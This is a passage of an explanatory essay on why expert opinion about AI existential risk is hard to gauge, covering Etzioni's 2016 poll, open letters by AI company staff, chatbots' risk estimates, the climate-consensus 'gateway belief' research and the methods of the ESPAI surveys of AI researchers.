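*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, introduces the disagreement over AI risk with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Readers learn from such a pair how wide the range of views is, but not where most experts fall within it. Extreme examples like these probably distort people's memory of the debate, but how much is conjecture.

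People can also mistake fame for expertise. By 2015 the best-known people warning about AI were Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the three was an AI researcher and countered with the opinions of people who were, starting with the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Another writer replied with a list of eminent researchers who took the risk seriously. Both lists could be accurate, because a field with thousands of members has enough distinguished people to fill a list for almost any opinion.

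A debate with one guest from each side presents the odds as 1 to 1, whatever share of the field each guest represents. This amounts to a k of 9 for a view that 10% of researchers hold, and a k of 99 for a view that 1% hold. Newspaper columns often have a similar structure. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* sets Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger against two sceptics. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, doubts that an "intelligence explosion" is as real as Anthropic thinks. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The column is a fair guide to the arguments, but a reader who judged the balance of opinion by counting the people on each side would see an even split.

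### When many reports have one source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when apparent agreement comes from a single source. In the first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic article, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

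Agreement was 15 points higher among readers who saw four separate experts than in the third group, and 13 points higher among readers who saw one expert four times. The difference between these two groups of readers was not statistically significant. Participants in every group were good at picking out the experts they had read about, so carelessness does not explain the result.

Readers might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials. Yousif and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with essays about a Swedish tax policy by students who could not have checked anything. The increases for the two kinds of agreement were 12 and 11 points. In a fourth experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or the same one. Even among the half who chose different sources, the two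 kinds of agreement produced no significant difference. However, the gap was six points and each group had only about 40 members, so these participants may have discounted the repeated source a little.

People did discount repetition when the question was whether a bear had appeared on a school campus. Four separate witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while four articles citing the same witness raised it by only 4. The illusion therefore seems strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking, such as forecasts of human extinction. Repetition also seems likely to inflate estimates of how many experts accept a claim, but Yousif and colleagues asked participants to rate only the claim itself.

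### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In March 2016 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent 193 of its Fellows a one-question survey on behalf of Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI. The question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that far outclasses the best human minds in almost every area, and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 Fellows who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni published the results that September under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

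Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked for a date, not about a threat, and had then reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so could not be worrying anyone. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried.

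The objection is correct. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, but the other 60 could have believed anything about its dangers, so the share of respondents who saw a threat could have been anywhere from 0 to 75%. The sample was also limited to AAAI Fellows, who have typically contributed to the field for ten years or more, and 113 of those invited did not reply.

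Dafoe and Russell's own evidence also needs care. They cite Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This question was at least about harm, but Dafoe and Russell add together two very different outcomes, and a respondent could reach 15% while thinking a catastrophe almost impossible. They also say that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than his respondents made.

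In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but defended his article as a source of unique data. He did not address the objection that the poll had no question about danger. Within about six weeks, readers of one magazine had seen claims that experts were not worried and that many were, and the data in the first article supported neither claim.

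### What open letters can and cannot count

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other experts signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 more than 50,000 people endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. They included five Nobel laureates, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement.

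Lists like these show that a view has serious supporters, but not what share of a field holds it, because organisers count the people who sign and not those who declined or never saw the text. People and organisations missing from a list usually don't explain why. Anthropic was an exception in the summer of 2026, when it was missing from a letter about open AI models and published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026).

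Who signs a public statement also depends on its wording. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares several examples. LeCun, a sceptic about existential risk, agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of guidelines for AI. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, signed an open letter calling for a pause in development, but Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. The one-sentence 2023 statement emphasised extinction but proposed no restrictions, and the companies' leaders signed it.

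*Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies. On the day it appeared, Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's employees who had signed it by dividing the number of signatories by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi includes Trask's figures in the post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees |
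|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | about 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Anthropic's employees were 3.7 times as likely to sign as employees of the other companies in the table. Because of this selection ratio, they supplied half of the signatures while making up only 21% of the workforce. Anyone who treated the list as a cross-section of the industry would have given Anthropic's employees far too much weight.

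From the table alone, support for the statement could have been anywhere from 4% of employees to nearly all of them. The other 96% did not necessarily oppose it, since it had been public for less than a day and many people may not have heard of it. The blogger thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, because far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. Both columns also include people who do no research, since LinkedIn counts everyone and the signatories include recruiters and salespeople.

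Even the signatories held different views, as their comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach seemed better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean present-day security failures, while some signatories meant machines that outcompete humanity. The blogger, who supports the statement, replied that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer people.

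Press reports then removed some of the qualifications. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". By September the Los Angeles Times was describing the statement as a request for the government to coordinate a global slowdown, a request that Sawyer, for one, had not made.

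Letters can still help colleagues learn one another's views. When Google and OpenAI employees wrote in 2026 about military uses of AI, they argued that pressure on their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A hesitant employee can see from a long list of names that others share their view, but it is harder to judge how many do.

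### "The people building AI", September 2026

Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe soon had support from colleagues. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* notes that Hubinger replied within minutes, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" That was a claim about a group, with no probability attached. In the next sentence he gave a probability, but only as his own view: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

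A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article says that "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" estimate a chance of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, and he gave it for a ten-year period, whereas "this decade" ends in 2030. The body of the article attributes the figure correctly to him, but a reader who stopped at the summary would form a second-order belief, about what a group of researchers thinks, for which Hubinger had provided no evidence.

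The posts alone give little indication of whether a small minority or a majority at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. By Trask's count the company had 5,567 employees. If 5% of them agreed, 278 people could have written something like Hubinger's reply, and if 60% agreed, more than 3,300 could have. Either group is easily large enough to produce two or three supportive posts.

*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, provides better evidence because it includes messages that employees wrote for one another. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that The New York Times saw. "It's just public-facing now." This makes it harder to believe that Coxon and Hubinger were isolated. But people choose which group chats to join, and somebody chose to show this one to a reporter. Marks's statement that concern rises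 with seniority covers more people, and he was in a position to know, but he gave no figures either.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall drew a different conclusion from the same posts. She told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' expected stock market listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Coxon's decision to give up his shares. It is less implausible for people who stayed, although publicly saying that their employer has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence would be an odd way to attract investors.

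Later endorsements added fewer independent voices than they seemed to. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) leads with the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so treating that statement and the September posts as separate confirmations counts both men twice.

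### What chatbots say about the risk

Someone who distrusts both open letters and headlines might ask a chatbot instead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers one version of ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question, using the survey's exact words. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in the 2023 survey.

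Kauk warns that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". The models are unlikely to have reached their answers independently. He thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by the training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations referred to things like surveys, experts or forecasters. A user who gets roughly the same figure from three chatbots is therefore in much the same position as the readers who saw one economist cited in four articles.

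The models' median of 10% is also slightly inaccurate as a report of expert opinion, since the researchers' median for this version of the question was 5%. The 10% matches the median for the version about losing control of AI systems, which is also the number people most often repeat in public. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if models learn from how often a number appears and not from which question it answered.

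Kauk used a single English prompt, and he notes that a model's output is not a belief. He also asked each model five times and averaged the answers, while each researcher answered once. Averaging makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are, but it cannot explain most of the difference in spread. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers, and the variation he reports between runs suggests that single answers would have raised the models' figure only to about six.

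## How does the public perceive expert agreement, and does it matter?

Most people learn what experts think secondhand, from news reports, social media and conversation. Psychologists have studied the resulting beliefs most closely for climate change, where the actual level of agreement is well established. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports that at least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. It also cites a 2014 survey in which only 12% of Americans put the figure at 90% or higher. Psychologists disagree about why so many people misjudge the level of agreement, and about whether correcting them changes anything else.

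### Whose expertise people accept

One explanation is that people's values affect which scientists they take seriously. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, call the underlying tendency to form beliefs about risks that suit one's values "cultural cognition". In their experiment, participants were more likely to accept the same scientist, who had strong credentials, as an expert when his position fitted their values. The study covered climate change, nuclear waste disposal and the carrying of concealed handguns.

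People will reach different estimates of the consensus if they count only the scientists they accept as experts. Suppose two people each hear from 100 climate scientists, 90 of whom accept human-caused climate change and ten of whom doubt it. The first person regards all ten doubters as experts but only 20 of the others, so she sees about 67% agreement. The second regards all 90 as experts but only two of the doubters, so he sees about 98%. Unlike the observers in the previous section, these two heard a fair sample of the field. They distorted it when they decided whose opinion counted, so hearing from more scientists would not correct their estimates.

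This account also gives a reason to doubt that announcing a consensus will help. Someone who can dismiss a scientist for holding a position they reject can also dismiss a statement that 97% of scientists agree, and might even react against it.

### One comment from each side

News coverage can mislead even people who have no stake in the question. Media critics call a report "false balance" when it gives two sides equal space although nearly all the experts are on one side. An obvious remedy is to say how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how well this works by giving readers exact figures.

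In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and the actual responses of a panel of leading economists, shown as the percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also saw a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

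The comments made the panel seem less united on issues where it largely agreed, but made little difference where it was already split. They also left participants less convinced that the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Yet anyone who looked at the carbon tax percentages could see that the 2% who disagreed had as many comments as the 93% who agreed, a 46-fold overrepresentation. When participants predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, however, the comments had no statistically significant distorting effect.

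Koehler's experiments with film reviews suggest that people can use the numbers and still misjudge how much experts agree. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, then estimated its overall score on a review website. Adding excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews hardly affected these estimates. In the first version, the good films averaged 88 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90 without them. But the third version also asked about the critics in general, and the excerpts had a large effect on how much participants thought the critics agreed. Participants who had read opposing excerpts rated agreement at 2.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had seen only the counts and 4.5 for those who had read two typical excerpts.

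One possible reason is that people struggle to discount evidence even when they know how it was selected. Koehler cites an older study in which people saw an interview with a prison guard. They knew the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty but still generalised from him to other guards.

Koehler's participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about unnamed films or complex economic questions, but many people have strong opinions about climate change. Northwestern University describes research on balanced coverage of climate change in which participants gave less weight to climate change deniers when a statement emphasised the broader expert consensus. This is compatible with Koehler's results, because all his participants had the true figures, so he did not test how much worse they would have done without them. Stating the balance of opinion probably helps, but readers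 who also see a quote from each side may still overestimate the division.

### From perceived agreement to support for action

Misjudging the consensus matters more if it affects people's other beliefs, and van der Linden and colleagues argue that it does. They call perceived agreement a "gateway belief". In their model, a message about the consensus raises people's estimates of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes people more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and it makes them more worried. These beliefs and worries then increase support for action.

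They tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Most participants saw one of ten versions of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The rest, the control group, read unrelated news. The message raised estimates of the consensus by 12.8 points compared with the control group. Each extra point on that estimate was associated with increases of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points in belief that humans are causing it, and 0.07 points in worry about it.

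If the model were right, each step's contribution would be the product of the published figures along the chain. The first belief, for example, would rise by 12.8 × 0.12, or about 1.5 points.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Change the model implies |
|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | +12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +1.5 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | +1.9 |
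| Worry about climate change | +1.3 |
| Support for people doing more about it | +0.5 |

The effect on support is about half a point on a scale of 100. That might still be worthwhile for a message that reaches millions of people, and van der Linden and colleagues point out that participants saw it only once. But even by the model's own estimates, the message changed what people want done very little, although it greatly changed what they think scientists believe.

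### Kahan's objection

Kahan disputes whether the experiment showed even this much. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he reanalyses the data and compares the people who saw a consensus message with the control group. After the message, the two groups' average support for action differed by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The differences in belief that climate change is happening, belief in human causation, and worry were not significant either. The original paper did report small increases in all four measures between the first and second rounds of questions, but its averages included the control group, who had never seen the message.

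His second objection is that the later steps in the model could be correlations that the message did not cause. Participants were randomly assigned to see the message, so it must explain why that group's estimates of the consensus were so much higher. But the amount by which each person raised their estimate was not random. People who raised it a lot may have been more attentive or more trusting than the others, and either trait could also have made them more willing to revise their beliefs about the climate.

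Kahan also criticises the question about human causation, which told participants to assume that climate change is happening, so someone who thinks it is not happening could give a higher answer without having changed their mind.

In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden and colleagues reply that the message did directly affect key beliefs about climate change. They maintain that it affects support indirectly, through those beliefs, as their model predicts, and they report a large replication as evidence.

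The original experiment divided 1,104 people among 11 conditions, so the control group had only about 100 members. Kahan's figures imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference in support, so chance alone would often produce a gap of two points or more. That comparison could not detect an effect of half a point. His reanalysis therefore shows that the experiment did not establish an effect on support, but it does not rule one out.

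### What larger studies found

Later studies agree well on the first step, that messages about expert consensus raise people's estimates of it. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who see a message will estimate the consensus as higher than the typical person who doesn't see one. For belief in the facts, the figure is about 55%, where 50% would mean no effect.

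*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found much the same with 10,527 people on six continents. Before seeing any message, 72% of participants underestimated the consensus. Counting everyone's answers, the average estimate was 8 percentage points too low in Germany and 21 too low in China. The classic 97% message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, and worry by about 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action. A second message added that 88% of experts regard climate change as a crisis, but it worked no better than the first.

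The participants were volunteers, not a cross-section of their countries. Over two thirds had a university degree, and nine people were from Lebanon. But messages were assigned at random, so the comparison between them is sound for the people who took part.

The study is also evidence against the prediction that values will make people reject the message. The messages changed perceived consensus more among right-leaning people and among people with less trust in climate scientists, although the researchers had expected the opposite for trust. Van der Linden and colleagues had also found a stronger response among Republicans than Democrats, but Republicans may have had more room to raise their estimates. Kahan cites two studies in which consensus messages backfired among some Americans, those with a free-market worldview in one and politically sophisticated Republicans in the other. Backfiring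 may therefore happen in some groups, but it does not seem to be the usual response.

This is compatible with the finding that people's own values affect how they judge individual scientists. A person may reject a scientist whose conclusion they dislike and still revise their estimate of expert agreement when told the figure for the whole field. Revising the estimate is easy if they don't also have to change their mind about the climate.

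It is still unclear whether the message eventually increases support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and concluded that it does. Van der Linden co-wrote it, according to the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page. The analysis estimates effects along the chain of beliefs, while the 27-country test compared the groups' support directly, so both results could be right if the effect is very small. But the analysis's estimates are only as credible as the assumption that each link is causal, which Kahan questions.

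The effects may not last either. In a study by Deryugina and Shurchkov that Kahan describes, a consensus message made people more confident that humans were causing climate change but did not increase their support for policies to limit it. Six months later, the extra confidence was no longer detectable.

Misinformation might have the opposite effect through the same chain, by making scientists seem more divided than they are. PsyPost reports that van der Linden and others have tested a version of the model with misinformation as a cause. If they are right, a campaign against a scientific finding could succeed by persuading people that scientists disagree, even if it persuades no one that the scientists are wrong.

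### How people explain a dispute

When experts really disagree, people cannot decide which side to believe just from an accurate count of how many experts hold each view. They also have to judge why the experts disagree. They may think that some experts are incompetent or biased, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

The debate about AI has examples of all three explanations. In the 2016 ESPAI survey, most machine learning researchers who answered the question said concerns about AI were largely due to misunderstandings of their field. Wendy Hall suspected some warnings from Anthropic's staff were marketing. Geoffrey Hinton said nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction.

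These explanations justify different responses to disagreement. If one side is incompetent or biased, it makes sense to ignore it and trust the other. If the evidence leaves the question open, neither side deserves much confidence, and people have to decide whether uncertainty is a reason to take precautions or to wait. Two people could therefore have the same accurate picture of how divided researchers are and still draw opposite conclusions. Cultural cognition may also affect which explanation people choose, since those who dislike a conclusion have a motive to look for bias among the experts who reached it.

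### What people think about AI and what they think experts think

A survey can measure how worried people are about AI without showing what they believe researchers think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from people who attended a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees answered a version of ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

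Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher estimate afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Among the ten who described their prior exposure to the arguments as "expert level", two lowered their estimates and eight kept theirs.

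People who choose to hear why AI will kill everyone are not typical of the public, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker even in an anonymous poll. The change also doesn't test the gateway model, because attendees heard an argument about AI and did not estimate how many researchers accept it. Some may have raised their estimates because they found Soares convincing, and others because an apparently well-informed speaker was so worried, but the survey could not distinguish between them.

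The opinion polls that Kestin and Soares use for comparison have the same limitation. Respondents said whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement from 2023, which called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither figure shows whether those who agreed thought most AI researchers shared their view or only a worried minority did.

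Kestin and Soares say that comparatively little research has examined how audiences judge the risk and change their minds about it. To measure what the public thinks researchers believe, a poll would have to ask something like "What percentage of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of this outcome?" and compare the answers with a survey of researchers.

### Why the climate results may not carry over

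The meta-analysis found that consensus messages had very similar effects for climate change and genetically modified food, so they can work on more than one subject. On both subjects, scientists had reached a conclusion that a message could report. But AI researchers have no comparable finding about extinction. They have given widely varying probabilities for something that has never happened.

Kestin and Soares based their question on one from ESPAI, which had a median answer of 5% in 2023. This is a median probability, and it could be 5% even if few respondents gave that answer. The 97% figure for climate change is instead the share of scientists who accept one particular conclusion. A reader who sees "97%" and "5%" in headlines could easily take both as measures of agreement and conclude that 5% of AI researchers believe in the danger.

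A writer could turn researchers' probabilities into a statement about agreement by choosing a threshold, but the threshold would largely determine the message. Suppose ten of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at zero, 45 put it at 5% and 45 put it at 20%. A campaigner could truthfully say that 90% of researchers think AI might cause a catastrophe, while an opponent could say, just as truthfully, that most put the risk at 5% or less. Both statements sound like a consensus, but they would probably push readers in opposite directions.

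Even an impartial message could move different people in different directions. Most people underestimate the consensus on climate change, so hearing the true figure usually raises their estimates. On AI, some people assume that hardly any researchers worry, and others that nearly all expect disaster. A median estimate of 5% might alarm the first group and reassure the second. If the audience at Harvard had deferred to that figure, their estimates would have fallen by a factor of about ten.

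People can also choose their experts more freely on AI than on climate change, because no group has proven expertise in predicting extinction. Someone who wants to dismiss an unwelcome survey can therefore say, with some justification, that its respondents were the wrong people to ask. That may leave more room for cultural cognition.

Koehler's results suggest that balanced reporting might do less harm here, at least on questions that really divide researchers, because opposing comments barely changed how people saw economists who were already split. But the economists in his study could only agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. When the answers are probabilities, pairing comments from the two extremes can still make a field look split into two camps.

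The last step, from belief to support for action, is also less straightforward for AI. In the gateway experiment, participants said whether people should do more or less to reduce climate change. As the first section explained, 70% of the researchers in one AI survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but they were divided on whether progress should be faster or slower. A message about the 70% would be closer to a climate consensus message than any median probability is, because most respondents share that position, but people would learn nothing from it about how likely a catastrophe is.

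It is hard to say whether telling people about AI researchers' views would have a larger or smaller effect than the climate messages had. The effect could be smaller because a wide spread of answers gives people less to defer to. But the climate messages did more to correct the beliefs of people who were unfamiliar with them, and many people have heard far less about surveys of AI researchers than about the 97%, so the effect could also be larger. An experiment could give one group the median alone, another the full range of answers and a third some unrelated news, then ask all participants what they think researchers believe and how likely they themselves consider a catastrophe. Comparing all three groups on both questions would avoid the gap in the original climate paper, which reported the message's effect on people's estimates of the consensus but not on their own beliefs.

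## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

In the most recent large surveys of AI researchers, the combined answers give machines a 50% chance of matching or beating people across very broad ranges of work by some point in the 2040s or later. The typical respondent puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 or 10%. But organisers have asked different people different questions, so differing results may not contradict each other.

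The table lists the main surveys. Four of its nine rows are rounds of ESPAI, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report what they believe is the largest survey so far of researchers' attitudes to AI in general. The last row comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Rows marked "history" predate ChatGPT, so they help show how opinion has changed but not what researchers think now.

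| Survey | When | Population | Answered | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 (history) | Four groups, including the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 of 549 | When will machines do most human professions as well as a typical person? | 50% chance by 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 (history) | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 | When will HLMI exist? | 50% chance by 2061 |
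| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 2019 (history) | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 524 of 3,030 | Should AI safety have a higher priority? | 68% said yes |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 (history) | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 738 of about 4,300 | When will HLMI exist? | 50% chance by 2059 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 of about 20,000 | When will HLMI exist? How likely is extinction or disempowerment? | 50% chance by 2047; median risk 5% |
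| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | AI researchers in over 90 countries | 4,260 (a 4% response rate) | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 54% said yes, 9% said the reverse |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,052 of 19,874, with 1,580 analysed | When will HLMI exist? How likely is extinction or disempowerment? | 50% chance by 2042; median risk 10% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Published 2025 | AI experts | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
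| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Experts chosen by the organisers | A panel of about 340 at its launch | When will most panelists agree that AGI exists? | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first row and the 2024 round give roughly the same date, but this doesn't mean researchers have returned to their original forecast. Müller and Bostrom asked about a much less capable machine, one that could do most professions as well as a typical person, while HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their respondents were also a different kind of group, since 72 of the 170 had come from conferences devoted to AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors.

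### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts chooses conferences and journals that publish AI research and writes to every author whose contact details it can find. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal. Under this rule, the organisers can't favour people whose opinions they already know, and outsiders can check who qualified. The rule also excludes anyone who doesn't publish in those venues. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round, because those companies publish less and less in those venues.

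AI Impacts also tries to keep people's views about risk from affecting whether they take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 for about 15 minutes. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. Before sending out the questions, AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while answering them, to learn how people understood the wording.

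At each stage of the questionnaire, AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one question, or one version of a question, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This lets AI Impacts ask far more questions than any one person would be willing to answer, and test several wordings on groups that differ only by chance.

Showing each question to a random subset of respondents makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. Suppose all 2,778 respondents answer a question and half say yes. The 95% margin of error from sampling is about 1.9 percentage points. If only a random quarter of them see the question, the margin doubles to about 3.7 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Even the larger margin is small compared with the differences of opinion the survey finds.

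The headline date for HLMI comes from an average of respondents' forecasts, not from the year that the middle respondent named. Some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others give the chance that it will exist within certain numbers of years. For the first round, the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2061 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the headline date is 2061, although only one of them thinks HLMI is as likely as not by then.

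### Why respondents seemed to skip the extinction questions

The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but only about a quarter of them answered a question about extinction within the next 100 years. A reader might naturally conclude that the rest skipped it. In that case, the 5% median could have come from a minority who answered because they were worried.

Only about a quarter of respondents saw that version of the question, according to AI Impacts' FAQ. About half saw the general version, which had no time limit, and about a quarter saw the one about losing control of AI systems. Two kinds of question mentioned extinction, and 97% of respondents answered one kind and 95% the other. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, was answered by 90%.

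The distinction matters because people who receive a question at random are a fair sample of all respondents, while people who choose to answer it may not be. AI Impacts also calculated how much the few people who did drop out could have skewed the results. About 5% of those who began the survey left before the end. If the five least concerned of every 100 respondents had left and the next five had skipped the extinction question, the original median respondent would rank about 40th from least to most concerned among the remaining 90, or near the 45th percentile. In the 2023 results, the answer at that percentile was still 5%.

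This calculation includes only people who opened the survey and answered at least one question, so it cannot show how researchers who ignored the invitation would have answered.

### From 2061 to 2042

ESPAI's headline date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by December 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect a change in the forecasts.

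Most of that change came after 2022. Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved only from 2061 to 2059, so the expected wait for HLMI shortened mainly because six years had passed. By the October 2023 round, the date had moved 12 years earlier, to 2047. (Grace and colleagues put the difference at 13 years, presumably because they round or fit the earlier date differently.) OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds, which makes it an obvious explanation, but the survey had no question about why respondents expected HLMI sooner. The date moved another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

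AI Impacts also changed who it surveyed during this period. Each round invites a new set of authors, and the 2023 round was the first to include all six venues, so a different mix of respondents could account for some of the 12 years. This is less likely to explain the last five, because the 2024 round used the same six venues, although a smaller share of those invited replied.

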